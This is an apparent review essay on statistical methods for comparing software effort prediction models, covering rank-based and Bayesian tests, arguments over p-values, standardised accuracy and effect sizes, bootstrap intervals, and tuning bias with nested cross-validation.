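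In their first example, models A and B each win on ten of 20 data sets by the same margin. A test of these two alone gives a p-value of 1. The researcher then adds models C, D and E. On the ten data sets where B wins, all three fall between A and B, so B is four ranks ahead. On the other ten, none falls between them, so A is only one rank ahead. The average ranks of A and B are now 1.5 apart, more than the critical difference of 1.4, so B is significantly better.

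This could easily happen by accident. Suppose a researcher tests a new model alongside several weaker variants of it and one established rival. On data sets where the new model wins, its variants may also beat the rival and push the rival down many ranks, but where the rival wins, the new model is only one rank behind. The variants therefore make the new model look better than it would without them. Effort studies that include many versions of estimation by analogy can have this problem.

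Extra models can also hide a real difference. In a simulation with 20 data sets, B was better than A by 1.5 standard deviations, and three other models were far better than both. The sign test, which counts wins, detected the difference between A and B 94% of the time. The mean-rank test detected it less than 5% of the time because its formula assumes that ranks vary more when there are more models, but A and B could never be more than one rank apart.

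Benavoli and colleagues also compared real classifiers on 54 data sets. They tested naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, against a more elaborate version called hidden naive Bayes, together with two of five other classifiers. The difference between the two versions was significant with seven of the ten possible pairs of other classifiers. A signed-rank test, which used only the results of the two versions, gave p = 0.0002 whichever pair was included.

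Their remedy is to compare each pair with a signed-rank or sign test and correct for the number of pairs. The threshold then still depends on the number of other models, but their performance no longer matters. The corrected threshold is hard to reach with few data sets. Five models make ten pairs, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005. On nine data sets, the signed-rank test can reach it only if one model beats the other on all nine (p = 2/512, or 0.004). With ten models the threshold is 0.0011, which the test cannot reach with fewer than 11 data sets. Holm's procedure does not help, because it begins at the same threshold.

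### A Bayesian version of the corrected t test

Benavoli and Corani also wanted to replace significance tests. A researcher usually wants to know how probable it is that one model is better, which a p-value does not show. Bayesian methods calculate this probability by starting with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible difference between the models is before seeing the data, and using the data to update it to a posterior distribution.

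Corani and Benavoli (2015), in *A Bayesian approach for comparing cross-validated algorithms on multiple data sets*, derived a posterior for cross-validated results. They assumed that the J differences between two models, one for each fold, are normally distributed around a true mean μ, with equal variances and the same correlation ρ between every two folds. With a prior that favours no value of μ over any other, the posterior for μ is a t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom and

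centre d̄, scale √( (1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)) S² )

Here d̄ and S² are the mean and variance of the differences. Corani and Benavoli set ρ to the share of data in each test fold, as Nadeau and Bengio had done, so the scale equals the standard error of the corrected t test. The posterior probability that B is better equals one minus the one-sided p-value.

The analyst defines a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. The posterior then gives three probabilities: that A is better by more than this margin, that B is, and that the two models are practically equivalent.

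Suppose a researcher runs ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation on 77 projects. A's MAR is on average 60 hours higher than B's, and the 100 fold differences have a standard deviation of 150 hours. The scale is 150 × √(1/100 + 1/9), or 52 hours. The corrected t test gives p = 0.25, which is not significant. If differences of up to 25 hours do not matter, the Bayesian analysis gives a 75% probability that B is better, 20% that the models are equivalent and 5% that A is better. The researcher can report that B is probably the better choice, but that this is far from certain.

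*Time for a change* gives a similar example with real data, in which one classifier had a 78.8% probability of being more accurate than another by at least one percentage point. The probability that the two were equivalent was 8.6%, and the probability that the other classifier was more accurate by at least the same margin was 12.6%. The tutorial suggests making a decision only when one of the three probabilities exceeds 95%. This is the best policy if a wrong decision is 20 times as bad as no decision.

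### What the equivalence region adds

The tutorial applied both approaches to ten pairs of classifiers on each of 54 data sets, 540 comparisons in all. The region of equivalence covered differences in accuracy of up to one percentage point in either direction.

| Corrected t test | Practically different | Practically equivalent | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant (199) | 142 | 6 | 51 |
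| Not significant (341) | 0 | 74 | 267 |

More than a quarter of the significant differences were not supported by the Bayesian test, because they might be too small to matter. The Bayesian test also found equivalence in 74 cases where the t test, which cannot show equivalence, found no significant difference. However, 40 of those 74 came from one pair of classifiers, a decision tree and a slightly modified version of the same tree. For the other nine pairs, the Bayesian test found equivalence in only 12% of the non-significant results. It left 59% of all comparisons undecided.

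Equivalence is even harder to establish with small effort data sets. In the example of 77 projects, the scale of the posterior is 52 hours. Even if the two models had the same average error, the probability of equivalence could exceed 95% only if differences of up to about 104 hours or more in either direction counted as equivalent.

### Learning from several data sets at once

To combine results across data sets, Corani and Benavoli treated each data set as a toss of a biased coin that lands on B with the posterior probability that B is better on that data set. They then calculated the probability that B is better on more than half of the data sets. Unlike the signed-rank test, this method accounts for the uncertainty in each result, but its conclusion applies only to the data sets in the study.

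*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) extended the conclusion to data sets not yet tested. In its hierarchical model, each data set has its own true difference between the classifiers, drawn from a common t distribution that allows for a few unusual data sets. The model estimates the common distribution and the individual differences together.

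As a result, it pulls uncertain estimates towards the overall average. In a simplified version, the estimate for data set i is

w d̄ᵢ + (1 − w) × overall average, where w = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σₑ²)

Here σ₀ is the standard deviation of the true difference between the models across data sets, and σₑ is the standard error of the result on one data set. Suppose a new model improves accuracy by 12 points on a small data set with a standard error of 6, while the average improvement is 2 points and σ₀ is 3. Then w = 9/(9 + 36) = 0.2, and the revised estimate is 4 points. This revision counteracts the exaggerated differences that small studies tend to produce. In simulations by Corani and colleagues, it reduced the mean squared error by about half with five data sets and by two thirds with 50.

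They also simulated two classifiers that differed by half a percentage point on average, which is within the region of equivalence. With 50 data sets, the signed-rank test found a significant difference about 25% of the time. The hierarchical model never found a practical difference, and it found the classifiers equivalent in about 40% of cases. However, it had less power than the signed-rank test to detect differences just outside the region. The two tests had similar power when the true difference was above two points.

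The model's probabilities are easy to misread. The probability reported for an outcome is the share of plausible versions of the common distribution in which that outcome is the most likely of the three on a new data set. A version with a 67% chance of equivalence and a 28% chance that B is practically better counts entirely toward equivalence. The reported probability of equivalence could therefore be 100% even if there were practical differences on a third of future data sets.

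### Objections to the Bayesian tests

The Bayesian tests assume a value for ρ, the correlation between folds, instead of estimating it, so the main difficulty of cross-validation remains. Corani and Benavoli proved that the most likely value of ρ under their model is zero whatever the data, so the data cannot be used to correct a bad assumption. In the example of 77 projects, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the probability that A is practically better from 5% to 13%. Corani and Benavoli also say they know of no method that separately represents the dependence caused by repeating the cross-validation.

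The region of equivalence is a choice as well, and it can decide the result. The same data give very different answers for three regions:

| Region, in hours | B better | Equivalent | A better |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to +10 | 83% | 8% | 9% |
| −25 to +25 | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| −100 to +100 | 22% | 78% | under 1% |

Corani and colleagues call one percentage point of accuracy a sensible default limit for practical equivalence, but accept that no limit is uniquely correct. They advise researchers who are unsure to show results for several limits. Effort prediction has no obvious default, because a difference of 25 hours is trivial for a project of 10,000 hours and large for one of 100. A company could base the limit on the cost of a wrong estimate, but a researcher who sets it after seeing the results can pick one that gives the conclusion they want.

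The results also depend on the prior. The single-data-set test uses a flat prior, under which a difference of 5,000 hours is as plausible as one of 50, so it does not shrink exaggerated results. The hierarchical model does shrink them, but it relies on assumptions about the common distribution. When Corani and colleagues changed the prior on the heaviness of that distribution's tails, the probability that hidden naive Bayes was practically better than a decision tree rose from 87% to 95%. Their default prior also restricts the average difference to between −1 and 1, which suits accuracy but not errors in hours.

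Different Bayesian methods can disagree about the same results. *Time for a change* compared a refined form of naive Bayes with a decision tree on 54 data sets. A Bayesian signed-rank test gave a 91% probability that the naive Bayes model was practically better. The hierarchical model put that probability at 46%, and gave a 51% probability that the two were practically equivalent. *Time for a change* prefers the hierarchical model because it allows for the uncertainty within each data set.

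The tutorial also argues that Bayesian analysts need not worry much about multiple comparisons, since two models are never exactly equal and the region of equivalence reduces false alarms. The region gives enough protection only if it is wide enough. Without a region, declaring a winner whenever either model has a probability above 95% of being better is equivalent to a two-sided test at the 10% level. Among the 45 pairs of ten equal models, this would produce 4.5 false winners on average. In the example of 77 projects, the rule becomes stricter than an ordinary 5% test only when the region extends at least 17 hours on each side of zero. The tutorial suggests that a hierarchical model of all the classifiers together would be a better safeguard, but leaves it to future research.

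### Use in 2025 and 2026

Frequentist tests were still in use in 2026, as Arawjo's simulations and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* illustrate. Two examples are too few to show how common the Bayesian tests have become. Free R and Python code for the Bayesian tests has been available since the tutorial appeared, so software is not an obstacle to using them. The hierarchical model took about three minutes to analyse 54 data sets on an ordinary computer of the time.

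## The case against p-values, and effect sizes measured against guessing (from 2007)

The Bayesian tests replace the p-value with the probability that one model is better. A few years before they appeared, J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, had proposed dropping significance tests without replacing them with another test. In *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting* (2007), he objected even to tests that researchers carry out and interpret correctly. Such tests were routine by then. He counted 11 papers that used them among the 12 in one 2005 issue of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, including one of his own.

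### Armstrong's objections

Some objections to p-values concern misuse. Researchers and journal reviewers misread significance, and journals tend to reject papers without a significant result, which distorts the published record. Other objections apply even when the test is used correctly. Often nobody believes the null hypothesis in the first place, so rejecting it, as in a test of whether car prices affect car sales, only confirms what everyone already knew. Researchers also treat a significant result as the end of the analysis before they have asked how large the effect is.

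Armstrong gave examples in which significance tests led to worse decisions. In 92% of the 38 mail-survey studies he and a co-author examined, researchers had concluded from significance tests that they did not need to adjust for people who had not replied. In a simulation by Paul Goodwin and Richard Lawton, correcting judgmental forecasts for bias only when the bias was significant produced less accurate forecasts than always correcting them.

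He recommended that researchers report effect sizes and confidence intervals, repeat their studies and combine the results in meta-analyses. He accepted that tests might help in other work, such as flagging problems on a quality-control chart or deciding whether to adjust a forecast for the season. But he opposed any use of them in reporting scientific findings. He challenged his critics to name a case in which a test had contributed to knowledge.

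### The tests on the M3 competition

His main example was the M3 competition, in which 24 methods forecast 3,003 time series. Its organisers had published their conclusions in 2000 without significance tests. Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005), in *The M3 Competition*, then tested four of these conclusions, comparing each method with the best and with the average. They agreed that complex methods were no more accurate than simple ones, but found that it "was not proven" that a combination of methods is better than the methods it combines.

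Armstrong replied that Koning and colleagues had tested a different claim. The combination averaged three methods, and its error was 4.7% lower than that of a typical component. Koning and colleagues had asked whether it was better than all three, which matters only to a forecaster who knows in advance which method will be best. Armstrong also listed 30 earlier comparisons, and the combination had a lower error than the typical component in every one. The reduction ranged from 3.4% to 24.2% and averaged 12.5%.

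That record looks overwhelming, but much of it follows from arithmetic. If f₁ and f₂ are two forecasts of an outcome y, then

|(f₁ + f₂)/2 − y| ≤ ( |f₁ − y| + |f₂ − y| ) / 2

If two forecasts are 80 and 130 and the outcome is 100, their errors are 20 and 30, an average of 25, while the average forecast of 105 is wrong by only 5. If both forecasts are too high or both too low, the error of the average forecast equals the average of the two errors. A simple average can therefore never have a larger mean absolute error than its components have on average, and the same is true of squared error. Only the size of the gain was in doubt, so a test of whether averaging does better would be pointless, as Armstrong said. For the same reason, 30 successes out of 30 are weak evidence that tests are unnecessary elsewhere.

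A combination is not guaranteed to be better than its best component. In effort prediction, Ihsine and Ihsine could not distinguish such gains from zero. The comparison can be unfair to the combination if researchers choose the best component after seeing the errors, because that component's low error is partly luck.

The other disagreement was about accuracy measures. Koning and colleagues found significant agreement among the measures used in the competition, and Armstrong feared that readers would conclude that the choice of measure hardly matters. His concern was reasonable, because a significant Kendall's rank correlation only rules out the possibility that two measures' rankings are unrelated. With 24 methods, the correlation can be significant even when the two measures put more than a third of all pairs of methods in opposite orders.

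### The replies

Goodwin, Keith Ord and Herman Stekler published commentaries alongside the paper, as Decision Science News' *Should you test for statistical significance* reported. According to Armstrong's rejoinder, *Statistical Significance Tests are Unnecessary Even When Properly Done and Properly Interpreted* (2007), all three agreed that researchers often use tests improperly and that readers misinterpret even the proper ones. Two of them rejected his main claim, that even correct tests are unnecessary, but he maintained it.

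Stekler co-wrote the M3 re-analysis, which had argued that rigorous testing is necessary because descriptive statistics alone can lead to wrong conclusions. The argument is strongest when many methods are compared. Even if 24 methods are equally good, one will have the lowest average error, and the averages alone do not show whether it would also have the lowest on other series.

In a similar argument among economists, Deirdre McCloskey and Stephen Ziliak had accused their colleagues of confusing statistical significance with importance. Andrew Gelman's blog post *Scott Cunningham writes* (2007) quotes the defence by Kevin Hoover and Mark Siegler, who called significance tests "a tool for the assessment of signal strength". Gelman thought that the null hypothesis of exactly zero effect is essentially always false, which makes Type I errors irrelevant. But he still preferred estimates to come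 with an assessment of their significance, because it conveys how uncertain they are. Mayer (2012) concluded that economists make the mistake less often than McCloskey and Ziliak claimed, but agreed with them that papers should show confidence intervals more often.

Effort prediction offers an answer to Armstrong's challenge. In the simulation by Myrtveit and colleagues, a valid test would have kept nearly all the samples that wrongly favoured analogy on MAR from being taken as evidence for it, but an effect size alone would not have shown that those samples were misleading.

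A confidence interval would have given the same warning, because a 95% interval excludes zero exactly when the matching test is significant at the 5% level. It also shows which differences are compatible with the data, so Armstrong had good reason to prefer it. But it uses the same standard error as the test, so it fails when the test does. *d lakens responds to confidence interval crusading journal editors* (2022), a post on the philosophy of statistics blog Error Statistics, supports adding intervals to tests "at least where the model assumptions hold adequately", but opposes allowing only intervals.

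Researchers continued to use significance tests. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, includes the M3 re-analysis among its examples of how to compare many methods. Some researchers now report p-values but don't take them literally. *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate* (2026) tested a correction to a forecasting method from 10, 12 or 24 starting dates, depending on the data set. The corrected method did better every time, which gives one-sided p-values of 0.001 or less. But the test periods overlap, so the paper treats these values as confirmation of a large effect, not as exact probabilities. On one set of retail sales, the correction reduced the error from 99.8% to 39%. A test is hardly necessary for a difference that large, but differences between effort models are rarely so clear.

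### Choosing a model and reporting a finding

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing the choice of which procedure to use with the task of showing that one is better. Suppose that a new procedure is better than the old one by 0.2 standard deviations of the paired differences, and that a company has 40 projects on which to compare them. If the company adopts whichever has the lower MAR on those projects, it makes the right choice about 90% of the time. If it switches only when the new procedure is significantly better, it switches 24% of the time and otherwise keeps the worse one. A company that has to use one of the two, and can switch at little cost, should choose the one with the lower MAR whether or not the difference is significant.

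In *On using predictive-ability tests in the selection of time-series prediction models*, Costantini and Kunst (2021) used simulations to examine whether selecting models by these tests favours simple models without making forecasts more accurate. In earlier simulations, they had found that adding a significance test failed to improve accuracy under many of the conditions they tried.

The situation is different for a researcher who publishes a claim, because if two procedures are equally good, the new one will have the lower MAR in about half of all studies. Readers who accepted every such result would collect many false improvements. With a valid two-sided 5% test, only one in 40 of these studies would report that the new procedure is significantly better.

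### Three questions for effort models

Shepperd and MacDonell (2012), in *Evaluating Prediction Systems in Software Project Estimation*, kept the significance test but added two questions. They first asked whether a model predicts better than random guessing, then tested whether its advantage over another model could be due to chance, and finally asked whether that advantage is large enough to matter in practice.

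Their random guess for a project is the actual effort of another project in the data set, picked at random. They repeat this for all projects, typically 1,000 times, and call the average error MAR_P0. Standardised accuracy is the percentage by which a model improves on it:

SA = (1 − MAR / MAR_P0) × 100

A perfect model has an SA of 100, guessing scores 0, and a model worse than guessing scores below 0. Unlike MAR, SA has no units, so researchers can use it to compare results between data sets recorded in hours and in months.

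For the size of a difference, they use Glass's Δ. With the sign chosen so that an improvement is positive, it is

Δ = (MAR of the baseline − MAR of the model) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the baseline's absolute residuals. The baseline can be guessing or an existing model. They interpret Δ by the psychologist Jacob Cohen's categories, in which about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

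They then re-examined three earlier studies that Shepperd had co-authored. They chose these for convenience and do not present them as typical of the field.

| Data set | Method | MAR | MMRE | SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson (16 projects) | Random guessing | 283.0 | 86% | 0% |
| | Variant of analogy | 331.6 | 99% | −17% |
| | Analogy adjusted towards the mean | 291.6 | 84% | −3% |
| Telecom1 (18 projects) | Random guessing | 269.2 | 237% | 0% |
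| | Analogy | 136.0 | 39% | 49.5% |
| | Stepwise regression | 124.7 | 86% | 53.7% |
| Desharnais (77 projects) | Random guessing | 4,149 | 142% | 0% |
| | Standard analogy | 2,265 | 52% | 45.4% |
| | With selected features | 1,794 | 46% | 56.8% |
| | With selected features and projects | 1,346 | 31% | 67.6% |

### Atkinson: two methods no better than guessing

The study of the Atkinson data had compared a variant of analogy with a version that moves its estimates towards the average. The adjustment reduced the MAR by 12%, but guessing had a lower MAR than either method, so the comparison gave no reason to use either. The original study had no baseline that would have shown this.

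Shepperd and MacDonell conclude that a model is really predicting only if its MAR is lower than that of 95% of guessing runs. For Atkinson, this limit was 210.8, which is 26% below the typical guess. With only 16 projects, a method that reduced the error of guessing by 20% would have failed this test. The limit also implies that the MARs of the guessing runs had a standard deviation of about 44, so roughly 40% of the runs were less accurate than the adjusted version. The data therefore show that the adjusted version was indistinguishable from guessing, but not that it was worse.

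### Guessing is an easy baseline to beat

Shepperd and MacDonell say that over many runs MAR_P0 converges on the result of using the sample mean. They confuse the average guess with the average error. If a project took 1,400 hours and the guess is equally likely to be 600 or 2,200, the average guess is exactly right, but every guess is wrong by 800 hours. Doing more runs gives a more precise estimate of this 800-hour error but does not reduce it.

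There is no need to simulate the guesses, because their expected error is the average absolute difference between all pairs of projects:

MAR_P0 = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ |yᵢ − yⱼ|, summed over all pairs i < j

In 2016, William Langdon and colleagues published an exact formula of this kind that also allows a project's own effort to be the guess, which changes n(n − 1) to n². This multiplies the result by (n − 1)/n, lowering it by 6% for 18 projects and about 1% for 77. The version above more closely matches leave-one-out cross-validation, in which no model may use the effort of the project it is predicting.

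For the ten invented projects in the first section, the formula gives 968 hours. The table compares this with two constant predictions that use no information about a project except that it belongs to the data set.

| Prediction | MAR in hours | SA |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 968 | 0% |
| Mean of the other nine projects | 733 | 24% |
| Median of the other nine projects | 685 | 29% |
| Procedure A | 383 | 60% |
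| Procedure B | 317 | 67% |

The median does better than the mean because it is the best constant prediction for absolute error, while the mean is best for squared error (Skeptric, *Constant Models*).

In large samples, always predicting the mean gives an SA of 29% if effort is normally distributed and 26% if it follows the skewed exponential distribution. The limits that a model had to exceed were 26% for Atkinson, 25% for Telecom1 and only 14% for Desharnais. A constant could therefore pass the first question, especially on Desharnais, the largest data set, even though Shepperd and MacDonell meant that question to catch models that make no meaningful use of a project's features. This doesn't change their three verdicts, because the Telecom1 and Desharnais models score far above 29% and the Atkinson methods fail even the easier comparison with guessing. But in another study, an SA of 25%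 may mean that the model has learned nothing from the features. Comparing the model with the median as well takes almost no extra work.

A simple regression is a stricter baseline than guessing. *A Baseline Model for Software Effort Estimation*, which Peter Whigham, Caitlin Owen and Stephen MacDonell published in 2015, proposes a linear regression that transforms its variables automatically. For each numerical variable, it uses the original values, their logarithms or their square roots, whichever are least skewed in the training data. There are no settings to tune, so two researchers who use the same splits should get the same baseline. A new method that doesn't improve on this baseline is hard to justify, even if it does much better than guessing.

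### Telecom1: a high p-value is not evidence of equality

Shepperd and Schofield concluded in 1997 that analogy was better than regression on the Telecom1 data, where analogy's MMRE was less than half as large. But MMRE is biased towards low estimates, and regression was slightly better when measured by MAR. Shepperd and MacDonell compared the two methods' absolute residuals with a Mann-Whitney test and obtained p = 0.714, "making it highly likely that there is no difference" in their size. They declared the two methods equivalent.

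The test does not support this conclusion, because it ignores the pairing of the errors and because a high p-value from only 18 projects is not evidence of equality. Azzeh and Elsheikh later also ignored the pairing.

A confidence interval would have shown the uncertainty. Regression's MAR was 11.3 lower than analogy's. If the paired differences had a standard deviation of 150, a value assumed for illustration, the 95% interval would run from an advantage of 86 for regression to an advantage of 63 for analogy. Either advantage would be large relative to analogy's MAR of 136. The data support neither the 1997 conclusion nor the claim that the two methods are equally accurate.

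One project could also determine which method has the lower MAR. Its actual effort was 992, and analogy predicted 123. That error of 869 is more than a third of analogy's total error over the 18 projects, and regression's total is only 203 lower. If regression's error on this project was below about 666, analogy had the lower total error on the other 17.

### Desharnais: when is an improvement too small?

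The third study had tried to improve analogy by searching for the best subset of features, and then also for the best subset of past projects. On the Desharnais data, selecting features reduced the MAR from 2,265 to 1,794 hours, with p = 0.035 in a signed-rank test. Shepperd and MacDonell calculated Δ as 471/2,664, or 0.177. Since this is below 0.2, they called the improvement significant but too small to matter.

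The p-value comes from a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in favour of the new version. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, which is not significant. A one-sided test is legitimate if the researcher chooses it before seeing the data, but in this case the result is significant only with a one-sided test.

The conclusion about the size of the improvement is also questionable. The improvement is 471 hours per project, or 21% of the error, which many companies would consider worthwhile. Δ is small because it divides by the spread of the errors across projects, which is huge in effort data. Even a model with no error would have a Δ of only 0.85 compared with standard analogy. A model must reduce the error by 24% for the effect to count as "small", by 59% for "medium" and by 94% for "large".

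The same problem affects a finding the paper calls sobering, that the best version of analogy has only a medium effect compared with guessing (Δ = 0.664). The highest possible Δ on these data is 4,149/4,220, or 0.98. Within one data set, Δ relative to guessing is SA multiplied by a constant, so a Δ of 0.664 is the same result as an SA of 67.6%, but Cohen's categories make it look modest.

Researchers also need to state which standard deviation they used. The 4,220 hours is the standard deviation for individual guesses. The MARs of whole guessing runs vary much less, with a standard deviation of about 360 hours, estimated from the best 5% of runs. Dividing by that figure would give a Δ of 7.8 instead of 0.664, and Δ would then grow with the number of projects, as a test statistic does.

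Pairing also affects effect sizes. In the ten-project example, procedure B is better by 66 hours. Dividing this by the standard deviation of A's residuals gives a Δ of 0.30, while dividing it by the standard deviation of the paired differences gives 0.93. Only the second figure reflects how consistent the gain is from project to project. A company would learn more from the plain result, a reduction of 66 hours, or 17%.

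A fixed limit of 0.2 can also reject two steps individually but accept them together. Selecting features improves standard analogy by 0.177, and selecting projects as well adds a further 0.184, so Shepperd and MacDonell treat neither step as a real improvement. Yet they accept the two steps together, at 0.345, as a small but worthwhile improvement. Researchers who dismissed every step below 0.2 could overlook steady progress.

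Their underlying point remains sound. With enough data, even trivial differences become statistically significant, and a small gain may not justify a complicated method. Whether it does depends on how serious the errors are and how many resources the method needs, and standardised categories of effect size account for neither.

### Do bootstrap intervals avoid the problem of dependence?

In his 2025 retrospective, Shepperd went further and criticised significance testing itself. Researchers want the probability of a hypothesis, which a p-value does not give, and the p-value assumes a null hypothesis that he called "some kind of straw man that nobody believes". A test also gives only a yes-or-no answer, when it is more useful to know how much better one model is. He now wishes that he and Schofield had reported effect sizes with confidence intervals, which a bootstrap can provide even when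 assumptions such as normality are hard to justify.

To bootstrap a comparison of two models, the analyst starts with the n paired differences, one per project, and draws n of them at random with replacement. The analyst calculates the mean of the draw, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the means. For the ten-project example, the interval is about 24 to 107 hours in B's favour. This interval has the advantages that Shepperd wants, since readers can see that the gain may be trivial or substantial.

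The bootstrap interval is somewhat too narrow for so few projects. The usual t interval runs from about 16 to 116 hours. If the differences were normally distributed, the bootstrap interval would contain the true value about 90% of the time instead of 95%.

Dependence between the resampled units is a more serious problem. The bootstrap does not need a normal distribution, but this simple version assumes that the units are independent. If an analyst resamples the 100 fold differences from ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation, the interval is as misleading as the naive t test. With a correlation of 0.1 between folds, a nominal 95% interval contains the true difference only about 43% of the time.

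Resampling projects avoids counting the same project ten times, but it ignores clustering by company. The analyst can resample whole companies to account for this, although the web-project data include only eight, which is too few for a reliable interval.

Resampling the differences also leaves the fitted models unchanged, so the interval does not fully reflect how results would vary with other training data. Repeating the entire cross-validation on projects redrawn with replacement refits the models but creates duplicates. With 77 projects and leave-one-out, about 63% of the held-out records would have an identical copy in the training set. These copies favour analogy, as near-duplicate records do, unless the analyst keeps all copies of a project on the same side of every split.

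Resampling the final errors also cannot remove a bias from tuning. If the search for the best features or past projects used the held-out cases, the bootstrap interval will be centred on an exaggerated gain.

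## Unequal tuning and unreported parameter settings (from 2009)

Even a test with the right standard error can mislead if one method is much better tuned than the other, because the test compares the methods only as the researcher set them up.

In 2009, Barbara Kitchenham and Emilia Mendes raised this problem in *Why comparative effort prediction studies may be invalid* for regression, the usual method of comparison in effort prediction. In *A Baseline Model for Software Effort Estimation*, Whigham, Owen and MacDonell quote their argument that a comparison with regression "will be scientifically valueless, if the regression techniques are applied incorrectly".

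### Badly built regressions

Effort data usually need preparation before they suit an ordinary linear regression. If effort stays in hours instead of logarithms, a few huge projects dominate the fit. The Desharnais data also code the programming language as 1 for Cobol, 2 for advanced Cobol and 3 for fourth-generation languages. If the analyst treats this code as a quantity, the fitted change in effort from Cobol to advanced Cobol must equal the change from advanced Cobol to fourth-generation languages. Kitchenham and Mendes showed that regression can predict effort well once the analyst transforms the variables and handles categories properly.

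Whigham and his co-authors name a 2014 study by Bardsiri and colleagues among those that ignored the warning. Bardsiri and colleagues combined analogy with clustering and an automatic search for good settings, and reported that this hybrid beat both multiple and stepwise regression. Whigham's team proposed an automatically transformed regression as a baseline. It had an MMRE of 45% on one data set and 48% on another, against roughly 50% and 60% for the hybrid. This suggests that the hybrid had beaten a badly built regression. The evidence is indirect, because the two studies used different random splits and because MMRE rewards the lower estimates that a regression on logarithms tends to produce.

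### How much tuning changes effort models

In *The impact of parameter tuning on software effort estimation using learning machines*, Song, Minku and Yao (2013) measured how much five methods depend on their settings. They went through each of three data sets in time order, training on all projects completed so far and predicting the next ten. Two of the methods use bagging, which trains many models on resampled data and averages their predictions.

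The table shows the MAR in person-hours, first with the software's default settings and then with the best settings in the study. The number of settings is the number of combinations in the search.

| Method | Settings | Kitchenham (145 projects) | Maxwell (62) | SingleISBSG (69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 375 | 2,475 → 2,046 | 7,893 → 5,358 | 3,682 → 2,755 |
| Bagged neural networks | 1,875 | 2,189 → 1,946 | 5,933 → 5,090 | 3,026 → 2,706 |
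| Regression tree | 180 | 2,618 → 2,249 | 5,931 → 5,630 | 3,145 → 2,752 |
| Bagged regression trees | 900 | 2,209 → 2,055 | 5,260 → 5,111 | 2,916 → 2,814 |
| Analogy | 11 | 2,315 → 1,890 | 5,667 → 4,643 | 3,394 → 2,937 |

On the Maxwell data, bagged trees are 407 hours better than analogy when both methods use their defaults, but analogy is 468 hours better when both are tuned. Tuning only the trees makes them 556 hours better than analogy, and tuning only analogy makes it 617 hours better than the trees. Two research groups could therefore publish opposite conclusions from the same 62 projects, and a valid test would not show why they disagreed.

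Neural networks were by far the most sensitive to parameter settings. With their worst settings, the calculations failed and produced average errors above 10¹³⁸ hours. Their best setting on all three data sets was the simplest, with a single hidden node. In forecasting by analogy, the default of one neighbour was always the worst, and three or five neighbours were best.

Song and colleagues chose the best settings on the same projects they used to report the error, so part of each improvement is luck. Luck should contribute more in a search over 1,875 combinations than in one over 11. The result for analogy is harder to dismiss, since its search was small and using a single neighbour gave the worst results on every data set.

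They concluded that analogy is not very sensitive to its settings, because the differences were small or medium in Cohen's categories. As on the Desharnais data, these categories understate the gain. A "small" effect of 0.15 on the Kitchenham data corresponds to an 18% reduction in error. The effect size divides the difference in error by the spread of the errors over time, which includes ten consecutive time steps with exceptionally large errors. One huge project passing through the ten-project test window would produce this pattern. The p-values are also far too small because the test windows overlap. For analogy on these data, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁶, but neighbouring windows share nine of their ten projects, so the 135 time steps contain only about 14 non-overlapping windows.

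Unequal tuning also occurs in large and careful studies. Song and colleagues point out that Dejaeger and colleagues tuned some of their 13 techniques and left others at default settings.

### Choosing settings on the projects used for scoring

Tuning both methods equally is not enough if the researcher chooses the settings on the same held-out projects later used for scoring. Myrtveit and colleagues did this when they chose the number of analogies in their 2005 simulation.

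Suppose a new method has 20 possible settings, each exactly as accurate on average as the rival method. A researcher has 40 projects, the rival's MAR is about 400 hours, and the difference in MAR between any one setting and the rival has a standard error of 30 hours. The table shows what happens if the researcher tries several settings, keeps the one with the lowest error, and runs a two-sided 5% test on the same projects.

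| Settings tried | Average apparent improvement | Chance that the new method is "significantly better" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 hours | 2.5% |
| 5 | 25 hours | 9% |
| 20 | 40 hours | 21% |
| 100 | 53 hours | 40% |

With 20 settings, the new method appears to reduce the error by 10% on average, although it is no better than the rival. Increasing the data to 160 projects would shrink the false improvement to 20 hours, but it would also halve the standard error, so the chance of a significant result would still be 21%.

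These figures assume that results are normally distributed and that two settings' errors are no more similar to each other than to the rival's. Neighbouring settings, such as five and six analogies, give very similar predictions, so trying 20 of them would produce less bias than the table shows.

In 2010, Cawley and Talbot measured the bias on 13 benchmark classification data sets. They compared tuning a classifier's two settings once on all the data with tuning them separately inside each of ten folds. Tuning on all the data gave a lower error rate on every data set, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, with a median of 0.20. The error rate was 26.3% instead of 27.5% on a breast cancer data set, and 3.7% instead of 4.3% on a thyroid data set.

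Biases of this size can make one model appear significantly better than others that perform about equally well. Cawley and Talbot compared three classifiers that had almost equal average ranks (1.92, 2.00 and 2.08) when they tuned each one separately for every split. They then re-evaluated the first classifier with a common shortcut, which takes the median of the settings chosen on the first five splits and uses it for every split. Its average rank improved to 1.23, while the other two, which they had not re-evaluated, worsened to 2.38 each. The first classifier was now significantly better than both on a signed-rank test. The gap of 1.15 ranks also exceeds the Nemenyi critical difference, which is 0.92 for three models on 13 data sets.

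A comparison can be unfair even when every method uses the same shortcut, because some methods benefit from it more than others. On five of the 13 data sets, the bias was significantly larger for this classifier than for one of its rivals. In another experiment, Cawley and Talbot chose the settings by a deliberately unreliable rule, and the shortcut hid how badly the resulting classifier performed.

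### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation prevents the held-out projects from influencing the settings. For each fold, the researcher

1. sets the fold aside;
2. cross-validates every setting on the remaining projects only;
3. trains a model on those projects with the setting that had the lowest error;
4. uses this model to predict the projects in the fold.

Different folds may lead to different settings, so the final score measures the whole procedure, including its tuning. To get a model for future use, the researcher repeats the search on all the projects.

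Nested cross-validation takes more computation than ordinary cross-validation. With 20 settings and ten folds at both levels, it fits 10 × (10 × 20 + 1) = 2,010 models instead of 200. With leave-one-out at both levels on 77 projects, the number rises to 117,117. This is still manageable for analogy or regression, but not for a method that takes minutes to train.

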